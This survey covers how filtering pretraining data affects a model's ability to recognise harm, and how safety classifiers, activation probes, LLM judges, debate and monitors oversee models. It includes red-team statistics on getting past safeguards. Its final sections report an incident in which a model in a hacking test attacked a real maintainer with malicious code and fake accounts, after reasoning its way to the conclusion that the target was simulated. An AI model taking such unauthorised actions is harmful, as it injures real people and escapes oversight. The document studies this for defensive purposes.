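In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added data instead of withholding it. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained a one-billion-parameter model twice on each mixture. All the models had the same amount of clean text, but those with more 4chan posts were trained on more text in total.

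The models got steadily better at detecting toxicity in ToxiGen as the share of 4chan data in their training rose. To look for this difference inside the network, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 points higher in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one trained without any. The gain was small, but more heads also reached high accuracy, and steering usually relies on those heads.

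Their explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They measure the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If E is 0, steering along one direction leaves every other feature alone. If it is 0.8, moving one unit along the direction for toxicity also moves the activity 0.8 units along the direction for something else. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, where the average entanglement can't fall below 0.43, features that seldom appeared in training were more entangled than the others. The difference shrank as they became more common. Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity is such a rare feature in filtered text. In the language models, however, they measured the accuracy of probes and not the angles between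 directions, so the explanation is still a hypothesis there.

They then steered the models away from toxicity by changing the activity of 30 attention heads. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity is the average Perspective score, out of 100, of the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts. The loss measures how badly the models predict ordinary web text, so lower is better.

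| Steering | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, whereas strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. Weak steering lowered toxicity by 33 points in the model trained on 4chan data and by 5 points in the clean one. Training on pairs of better and worse replies also favoured the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data, which had a toxicity of 27.5 afterwards, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. When the share of 4chan data exceeded 10 per cent, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

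4chan differs from C4 in slang, layout and subject as well as in toxicity. A model trained on both could develop a direction for the forum's style, and steering away from that style would make its writing less toxic without improving its judgement. The better detection on ToxiGen suggests that style isn't the whole explanation, because those texts don't come from 4chan. But the steering results concern only what the models wrote, and a model that is easy to steer away from insults could still be mediocre at judging them.

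### Safety training after a clean start

If models need some contact with bad material to recognise it, filtering might also weaken later safety training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models on different selections. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally trained it on school mathematics problems. Harmless training of this kind is known to weaken refusals. The researchers then counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

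| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| All of the web text | 38.8 |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 |
| Plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1 |
| Plus moral education based on the same text | 20.0 |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues conclude that it failed to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. This is possible, but the difference is five points, and the test measures compliance with harmful requests, so the model may have recognised the requests but retained less of its refusal training. The safest text was also only part of the web text, so the model may have missed useful material unrelated to harm.

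The larger gains came from text that included a moral judgment. In one example, the researchers turned a web page about souvenir postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a mother explains to her child what happened and why it was wrong. The refusals and the moral education also state what is bad about a request. If judging harm consists largely of knowing what people condemn, this kind of text should help most, and a large amount of abusive text without commentary might teach the same thing less efficiently.

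Maini and colleagues also tried marking unsafe text instead of rewriting it. They inserted a special marker at random places in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker when a text was harmful. The marker's probability can then be used to estimate whether the text the model is writing is harmful. As the model generates a reply, the software compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the marker is most likely. About 8 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the markers were in the pretraining text, compared with about 30 per cent when they were introduced only in later training. Training on harmful text and its label together from early on therefore helped, although this experiment again measured how the model behaved when its judgements were used, not how accurate those judgements were.

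### Filtering out biology and medicine

Filtering has a better record when the target is factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. Another used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored those classified as harmless.

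Deep Ignorance tested models trained on filtered data with the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so the paper dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, the models scored each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities showed no decline. They also resisted learning the removed material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

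O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt to supply the missing facts. The filtered models answered well. Models that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the network's activity on dangerous text, often failed even though the prompt contained the answer. Filtering therefore removed facts but left the ability to read about the subject, which makes it much better than circuit breaking for studying judgement separately from knowledge. However, the questions only required the models to report facts, so they didn't test judgement. The filtered models also hadn't been trained as chatbots, so there was no refusal to measure.

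Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to testing evaluation. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical content as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology. They noted that harmless documents often contain a few medical sentences, so filtering whole documents either discards useful text or leaves medical text in.

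To label individual tokens, the researchers took a sparse autoencoder for an existing model and selected about 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not only "catheter". Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a smaller classifier.

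The study compared three treatments of medical text in the training data. Document filtering removed every document that a classifier labelled as medical. Loss masking left medical tokens in place as context but did not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaced medical tokens with a marker for hidden text, so the model did not receive them even as context.

Token filtering had the strongest effect, and the effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on Indian medical entrance exams and questions from the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering also made them slightly worse at biology, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

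The models' written answers were often absurd. When asked how adults get botulism, the answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The answer from the model trained with token removal described botulism as a kind of cell division. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activity towards a random vector. Restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as many tokens of further training after token removal as after RMU, so the knowledge was evidently missing and not just hidden.

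### Recognising medicine without knowing it

The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on each model to separate medical tokens from others, and the probes on filtered models did only slightly worse than the probe on an ordinary model. Small models with token filtering lagged behind, but the gap closed as model size increased.

The researchers next trained their largest models, which had already learned to chat, to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The medical questions were ones that people commonly type into search engines, and the others were everyday instructions. On new questions, the model with token removal refused medical ones at twice the rate of the ordinary model, and it did not refuse notably more of the others. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the ordinary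 model. The model with document filtering refused everyday instructions almost as often as medical questions.

This looks like the opposite of the toxicity results, since the model that knew least about medicine learned best when to refuse. Rathi and Radford propose that it had learned to detect unfamiliar material. A model trained with token removal has rarely seen a word like "thrombus", so medical questions look different from its other input. Refusal training only has to teach it to refuse questions that look unfamiliar. Similarly, someone who knows no Finnish can pick out the Finnish pages in a pile of English ones without being able to tell whether a page contains a recipe or a threat.

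On this account, toxicity is different because toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words. A model trained only on polite text still learns the words in "people like you should go back where you came from", but to recognise the insult it also needs to learn how people use such sentences.

If the account is right, a filtered model should be good at separating medicine from everything else but bad at making distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford tested this with papers on neurology and infectious disease, both of which they counted as medicine. Models with token filtering separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as the ordinary model did. But they were substantially worse than the ordinary model at telling the two subjects apart, and also worse than the model with document filtering.

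This result removes most of the apparent conflict. The toxicity tests required models to distinguish among texts in familiar language, while the first medical tests required them to notice a whole subject they had never studied. When the medical test also required models to make distinctions within the missing subject, filtering did harm there too. An unfamiliarity signal could separate medical text from other text perfectly (AUROC of 1) and still be no better than chance (AUROC of 0.5) at separating right medical answers from wrong ones.

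Rathi and Radford tested neurology against infectious disease only on models with 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of those in the refusal experiment, which is a serious weakness. The gap in recognising medical tokens closed as models grew, and the gap between neurology and infectious disease might too. A larger model could perhaps use the ordinary words around medical terms, such as "outbreak" or "memory", to tell the two subjects apart. Those clues would probably not be enough to grade a diagnosis, but nobody has measured that either.

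### How well does unfamiliarity explain the results?

The difference between token removal and loss masking fits the account if what matters is whether medical words appeared in the model's training input. With loss masking, the model was not trained to predict these words, but they still appeared in its context and helped it predict other words. They were therefore less unfamiliar to it than with token removal, and it refused no more often than the ordinary model.

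Document filtering also left many medical words in the training text. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77 per cent of documents, but the document filter removed only 18 per cent, so more than half of all documents contained medical tokens and stayed in. The resulting model may have seen enough medical language for it to be familiar, but too little to learn a clear concept of medicine, though this is only a guess. The failure was partly due to the format of the refusals. When the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the model with document filtering seldom refused everyday instructions.

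Probes separated medical tokens from other tokens most clearly in the ordinary model, yet it refused medical questions half as often as the model with token removal. Since it could recognise medicine, it must have been less inclined to refuse, perhaps because a model that knows a good answer is harder to train out of giving it. The higher refusal rate of the model with token removal is therefore not a sign of better evaluation, and the probe results are the better guide to what the filtered models could recognise.

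Longpre and colleagues' word filter roughly tests the same idea on toxicity. It removed every document containing a listed obscenity, which should have made those words unfamiliar to the model. Later training on labelled examples could then have taught the model that unfamiliar words signal toxicity. If unfamiliarity were enough for the model to recognise toxicity, this filter should have harmed recognition less than a filter based on toxicity scores. On C4, the word filter and the filter at a score of 0.5 kept similar amounts of text, and both lowered recognition by 1.8 per cent. On the Pile, both lowered it by 1.6 per cent. Making the obscenities unfamiliar therefore gave no visible protection. The result is still compatible with Rathi and Radford's account, because many of the test examples probably insult people without obscenities.

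### Propensities and precise knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had offered a different explanation for why filtering worked on biology and not on toxicity. They distinguish propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, from precise knowledge, such as the facts of virology. A propensity doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. Precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. They suggest that a model needs to see bad material in order to resist it only in the case of propensities, and they acknowledge that this is speculation.

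To support the distinction, they attacked models released by Maini and colleagues. The versions with filtered training data were not consistently harder to make harmful through further training than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of harmful replies also led them to produce harmful replies. The filtered biology models, by contrast, resisted long retraining. Teaching a model virology takes far more text than the few lines an attacker needs to show it how to be rude.

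This account of what filtering can remove is persuasive but slightly too simple. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved the production of toxic text, which is a large effect on a propensity. Filtering seems to weaken such propensities in an unmodified model but to offer little protection against deliberate attempts to restore them.

The distinction is less helpful for evaluation, because recognising toxicity is neither a propensity nor a precise fact. A model can be very good at spotting insults and never write one. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models lost something closer to diffuse knowledge of how people insult each other, which phrases carry a second meaning, and who is usually the target. No single document teaches this, which would explain why the loss was gradual and became large only under the strictest filter. Judging whether an answer about virology is correct requires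 precise facts, so a filter that removes those facts should impair a model's judgment much more abruptly. That would fit with how LLM judges fail on questions they can't answer themselves, but O'Brien and colleagues did not ask their models to grade anything.

The two explanations are compatible. The distinction between propensities and knowledge is about what a filter can remove, while the unfamiliarity explanation is about what a model can still recognise afterwards. Only the second yields a prediction about evaluation, and so far only the comparison of neurology with infectious disease has tested it directly.

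### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is a convenient stand-in for dangerous knowledge because it has a large vocabulary of its own, so filtering it out clearly separates the words a model has seen from those it hasn't. Dangerous biology can't be separated as clearly, because a paper on making a virus more infectious uses many of the same terms as a paper on making a vaccine, which a developer would want to keep. The model would then know most of the words in a dangerous request, so unfamiliar words could be a much weaker signal than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. A broader filter would restore the signal but also remove useful biology.

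Sorting subjects is also a different task from judging harm. A model could tell neurology from infectious disease without knowing which questions about them are dangerous, and a model that confuses the two might still object to a request that mentions poisoning someone. The comparison shows that filtering can blur distinctions within a missing subject, but not that it would also blur the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. When the researchers trained refusal, they used ordinary health questions, which a model would have no reason to consider harmful.

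O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, trained on the same amount of text. A researcher could give both versions the same chat training, then ask each which of two similar biology requests is dangerous, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

Unfamiliarity would be no use against some requests, such as the one for a stronger cleaner. A model that had never read any chemistry would still know every word in it, because people write about cleaning products in everyday contexts such as advice on removing stains, so the request would not look strange. If the user wrote chemical formulas instead, the model might well find them unfamiliar, but it would find the formula for aspirin just as unfamiliar.

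## What safety filters and AI overseers need to know

Companies that run chatbots add safeguards in case the model fails to refuse a dangerous request. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A common safeguard is a safety filter, and the three main designs get their knowledge of the subject from different sources.

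### Where filters get their knowledge

A separate classifier is usually a small language model that the developer trains further on labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Its knowledge comes from its own pretraining and from these examples. An early version from Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), made the chatbot refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running it.

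A probe reads the internal activity of the model answering the user, as Latent Guard does. It can draw on anything that model represents about the request, and it adds very little computation because the model produces this activity anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

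The third design is a general language model that receives a written policy along with the request and returns a verdict. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. A policy can also state some of the relevant facts, much as a reference answer does for an LLM judge, but the rest has to come from the model's training.

Developers often combine these designs. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent to a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score averages the two, with slightly more weight on the probe. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

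| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | User traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

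The newest system clearly uses much less compute. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the third system's rate, they would have found only one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so the newest system may be no harder to defeat.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that averaging the probe and the classifier helped because the two tended to make different mistakes. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The researchers don't give a cause, but this would happen if the probe relied more on a request's subject and less on what the user wanted to do.

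### Errors within a subject

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports separate error rates for requests inside and outside a sensitive subject. The researchers trained probes on the activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with three Gemini models instructed in writing to do the same. The table shows error rates on short prompts for these models and for the probe the researchers chose for further study.

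| Filter | Harmless coding requests flagged (%) | Harmless security questions flagged (%) | Attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with instructions | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 |
| Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |

Every filter flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless coding requests but at least 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Experts had chosen these questions to resemble attacks, so they were harder to classify than typical security questions. Even so, the difference suggests that a filter can be very good at ignoring other subjects but much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests on the subject it screens for.

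The last two columns also compare two ways of using the same model. The probe on Flash missed as many attacks as Flash with instructions and flagged half as many harmless security questions, though it had the advantage of training on labelled examples. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, however, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash with instructions missed 21 per cent, so which method did better depended on the kind of request.

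Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sending the rest to Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini.

A newer probe appears to detect harmful content better than a separate language model does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, a model with 501 billion. They divided long conversations into chunks and labelled each one, so that the probe could learn to raise its score at a harmful request and lower it if the model refused. When both filters were set to flag at most 5 per cent of difficult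 harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model that read only the text, detected 72.7 per cent. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6 per cent.

The comparison probably favours the probe, because language models supplied the labels and the probe had learned from over a million of these labels. Kimi K3 had to apply the policy without that training. Part of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the probe's familiarity with how the labellers applied the policy. Some of the knowledge in a probe thus comes from whoever labels its examples.

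### A million requests

The difference between recognising a subject and recognising danger matters most when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 20,000 concern virology, and 100 of those are hazardous. A filter that recognises only the topic would flag all 20,000, though only 0.5 per cent of them are hazardous. Blocking them all would mean refusing 19,900 harmless requests from people such as virologists, nurses and students.

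A better filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 19,900 virology requests. The share of flagged requests that are hazardous is then

95 / (95 + 0.02 × 19,900) = 95 / 493,

or 19 per cent. This filter is right about 98 per cent of virology requests, yet four out of five of its alarms are false. With the error rates of the Gemini probe on security questions, it would flag about 1,430 virology requests, of which 6 per cent would be hazardous.

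493 requests in a million is 0.049 per cent, almost exactly the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest system refused. Users can tolerate a refusal rate this low, but it doesn't show how many of the refused requests were dangerous.

A topic filter can still be useful as a first stage. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a system whose first tier is "a fast, topical classifier model" that only determines whether the content relates to biology. A more compute-intensive model then examines the content that the first tier passes on. In the virology example, that model would read only 2 per cent of the traffic.

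### Filtering requests to a model without virology

Suppose the developer has removed knowledge of virology from the chatbot and wants to use a probe on it as the filter. The probes described above all read models that had kept their knowledge of the subject. If the developer removed virology by token-level filtering, the evidence from medicine suggests that the probe would still recognise virology as a subject but might be poor at telling virology requests apart. In the worst case, hazardous and harmless virology requests would get equally high scores on average, and the developer could only choose how many to flag.

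| Filter | Requests flagged | Hazardous requests caught | Flagged requests that are hazardous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Knowledgeable filter | 493 | 95 | 19 |
| Worst-case probe, set to catch 95 | 19,000 | 95 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case probe, set to flag 493 | 493 | 2 or 3 | 0.5 |

A real probe would probably do better than this on requests that mention an intention to hurt people, but not on requests that are dangerous because of a technical detail. Labelled examples might help the probe with common cases, but they couldn't replace knowledge of a whole field.

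How well a probe will work is harder to predict after unlearning with RMU, which pushes the model's activations on all virology text towards one random vector. This should make it very easy for a probe to detect that a text is about virology, but hard to distinguish one virology text from another unless the probe also uses layers that RMU has left unchanged.

A poor filter may not matter for a chatbot that works only from memory, because a model without knowledge of virology can't answer the hazardous requests either. But many models now search the web and read documents, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biology when the prompt contained the facts. The same facts might also help the probe recognise the danger, as a reference answer helps a judge, but this is untested.

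Alternatively, the developer could guard the less knowledgeable chatbot with a second model that has learned virology and is trained to output only a verdict. A probe that takes little compute would run on the chatbot and pass virology requests to this filter. Even the worst-case probe can identify those requests. The filter would then flag 493 of the 20,000, as in the table. The probe would pass on 2 per cent of traffic, well below the 5.5 per cent that Anthropic's probe already passes on.

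This reverses the current arrangement, in which a small model such as Haiku guards a larger one that probably knows more. It also has drawbacks. Users receive only the filter's verdicts, but the dangerous knowledge still exists inside the company, so the filter's weights need protection from theft. A request that doesn't look like virology would not reach the filter, and everyday wording can hide a technical danger, as in the question about a stronger cleaner. A developer that publishes its model's weights would gain little, because it doesn't run the copies that other people download, and publishing the filter too would release the knowledge that the developer had removed from the model. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, however, the knowledgeable filter seems the better choice.

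### Weaker models judging stronger ones

LLM judges face a similar problem when developers use them to oversee more capable models. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that, without a reference answer, "to grade, one must first be able to answer". The formula for a judge that compares answers relies on the same assumption. If it holds, a developer can estimate how far to trust a judge by giving it the questions without any answers to grade. The paper limits the hypothesis to questions with a single answer. According to the paper, judges should do better than their own answers would suggest when they have a marking scheme, outside evidence or a quick check, such as whether the units in a calculation are right.

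References still help recent models a lot. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fast models that specialise in verdicts on JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the correct one of two answers. One of these models, Jev, was right 66.6 per cent of the time without a reference, compared with 94.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with written reasoning. With a reference, 11 of 14 fast models scored between 90.3 and 93.4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from Opus.

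But references harmed some judgements that have no single right answer. On a test of judging how well replies follow precise instructions, accuracy was 28 per cent with a reference and 50 per cent with a checklist. A good reply can differ from the reference in many ways, so similarity to it is a poor measure of quality.

A reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable either. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges mark 4,530 answers about a type of solar cell, of which only 20.4 per cent were correct. Judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not tell right answers from wrong ones without a reference. With one, Qwen3 14B wrongly passed 10.3 per cent of the wrong answers and failed 16.6 per cent of the right ones. Because wrong answers were so common, they made up about a third of the answers it passed. An overseer checking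 a model working at the limit of its ability will often face mostly wrong answers too.

Tools can supply what a judge lacks, for example by running a program to see whether it works. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the one it has to grade, and treats tools that carry out checks as an extension of this principle. The recommendation addresses the risk that a model trained on rewards from a judge with no reference answer will learn to write wrong answers that persuade the judge. Using a larger judge or several different judges doesn't reliably solve this problem. Committing to an answer first makes a judge harder to persuade, but its verdicts on questions it can't answer will still be poor.

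### What debate adds

Debate is meant to help a weaker judge by giving it arguments from stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which a stronger model proposes an answer and the same model, acting as critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The weaker judge reads both arguments and decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge reads only the proposer's argument.

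The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's score when debate replaced consultancy. The score averages the judge's F1 on right answers and its F1 on wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving every answer.

| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with debate |
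|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B (73.7) | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2) | Qwen3 4B (52.0) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8) | +15.7 |

The small changes in the second and third rows were not statistically significant. In the other three pairs, debate helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to an example that contradicted a proposed puzzle solution, and a judge can check such evidence even if it could not have found it.

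Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference in how many problems the two models could solve doesn't explain where it helped. Among the programming pairs, that difference was 8.5 points in the pair that benefited and 8.7 and 13.2 points in the pairs that did not. Where the critic was not better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the judges checked the answers much less often once a critic had taken part, and treated its objections as testimony to summarise. This suggests that skill at judging can differ from skill at answering, but the evidence comes from five pairs of models, and Elasky and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

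The experiment also used problems that contain everything needed to check an answer. Debate might help less when the judge lacks relevant facts. If a critic objects that an accounting standard doesn't permit a certain treatment of a lease, a judge that doesn't know the standard can't confirm the objection by reasoning about it. Elasky and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge could not. Debate helped there, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. So some of the benefit in those studies came from giving the judge evidence rather than improving how it evaluated that evidence.

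A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A developer could therefore ask for one critique instead of a longer debate. One critique may not be enough for overseeing much stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in strength between the overseer and the model, oversight was most successful in debate, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger.

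### A model that condemns an attack and carries it out

Instead of using a separate judge, a developer might ask a model to assess its own planned actions. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that this can fail badly. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The test ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic applies to its public models.

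Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation, starting just before the attack, when the model had only a written summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

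With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often realised it might be in a test of its behaviour.

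This is a gap between evaluation and action, although nobody had steered the models or removed their refusals. One possible cause is that the models often made no evaluation during the task. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack. Similarly, Minerva knew the capital of France but didn't compare it with a false premise unless the question called for it.

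Inattention doesn't explain every error, because Mythos 5 sometimes considered whether the maintainer was real and reached the wrong answer for bad reasons. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, which is plausible because mistakes from simple ignorance should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

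But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. A model's answer to a separate question can therefore vary with the prompt, like its other verdicts, and doesn't directly show what the model believes while it works.

A developer could try to use the gap by asking a fresh copy of the model to judge each planned action and blocking those it condemns. That might have stopped the attacks in the runs with many additions. It would probably have failed in the original incident, because without the additions Mythos 5 usually did not say that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. The copy would also have needed better information about the maintainer.

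A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning can have the same problem. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident, investigated by Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model had justified its actions with invalid reasoning. An overseer that takes its facts from the model it oversees will tend to repeat that model's mistakes. To judge the attack correctly, the overseer needs an independent way to check whether the maintainer exists.

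### Monitors that translate internal activity

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore prioritized tools that inspect models' internal activity directly.

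Some of these tools translate the activity into ordinary language, an approach that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced to a general audience. Unlike a probe, which returns a score for something it was trained to detect, a translation can mention something nobody had thought to train a probe for, such as a suspicion that the current task is a test. Lindsey says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

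A person or another model would still have to evaluate even a perfect translation. If Mythos 5 internally represented the maintainer as simulated, an accurate translation would contain the same error, and the reader would have to find out that it was false. Translation should help more when a model has recognised the danger but left it out of its written reasoning, because the monitor could then pass on a correct verdict that the model had reached but not acted on.
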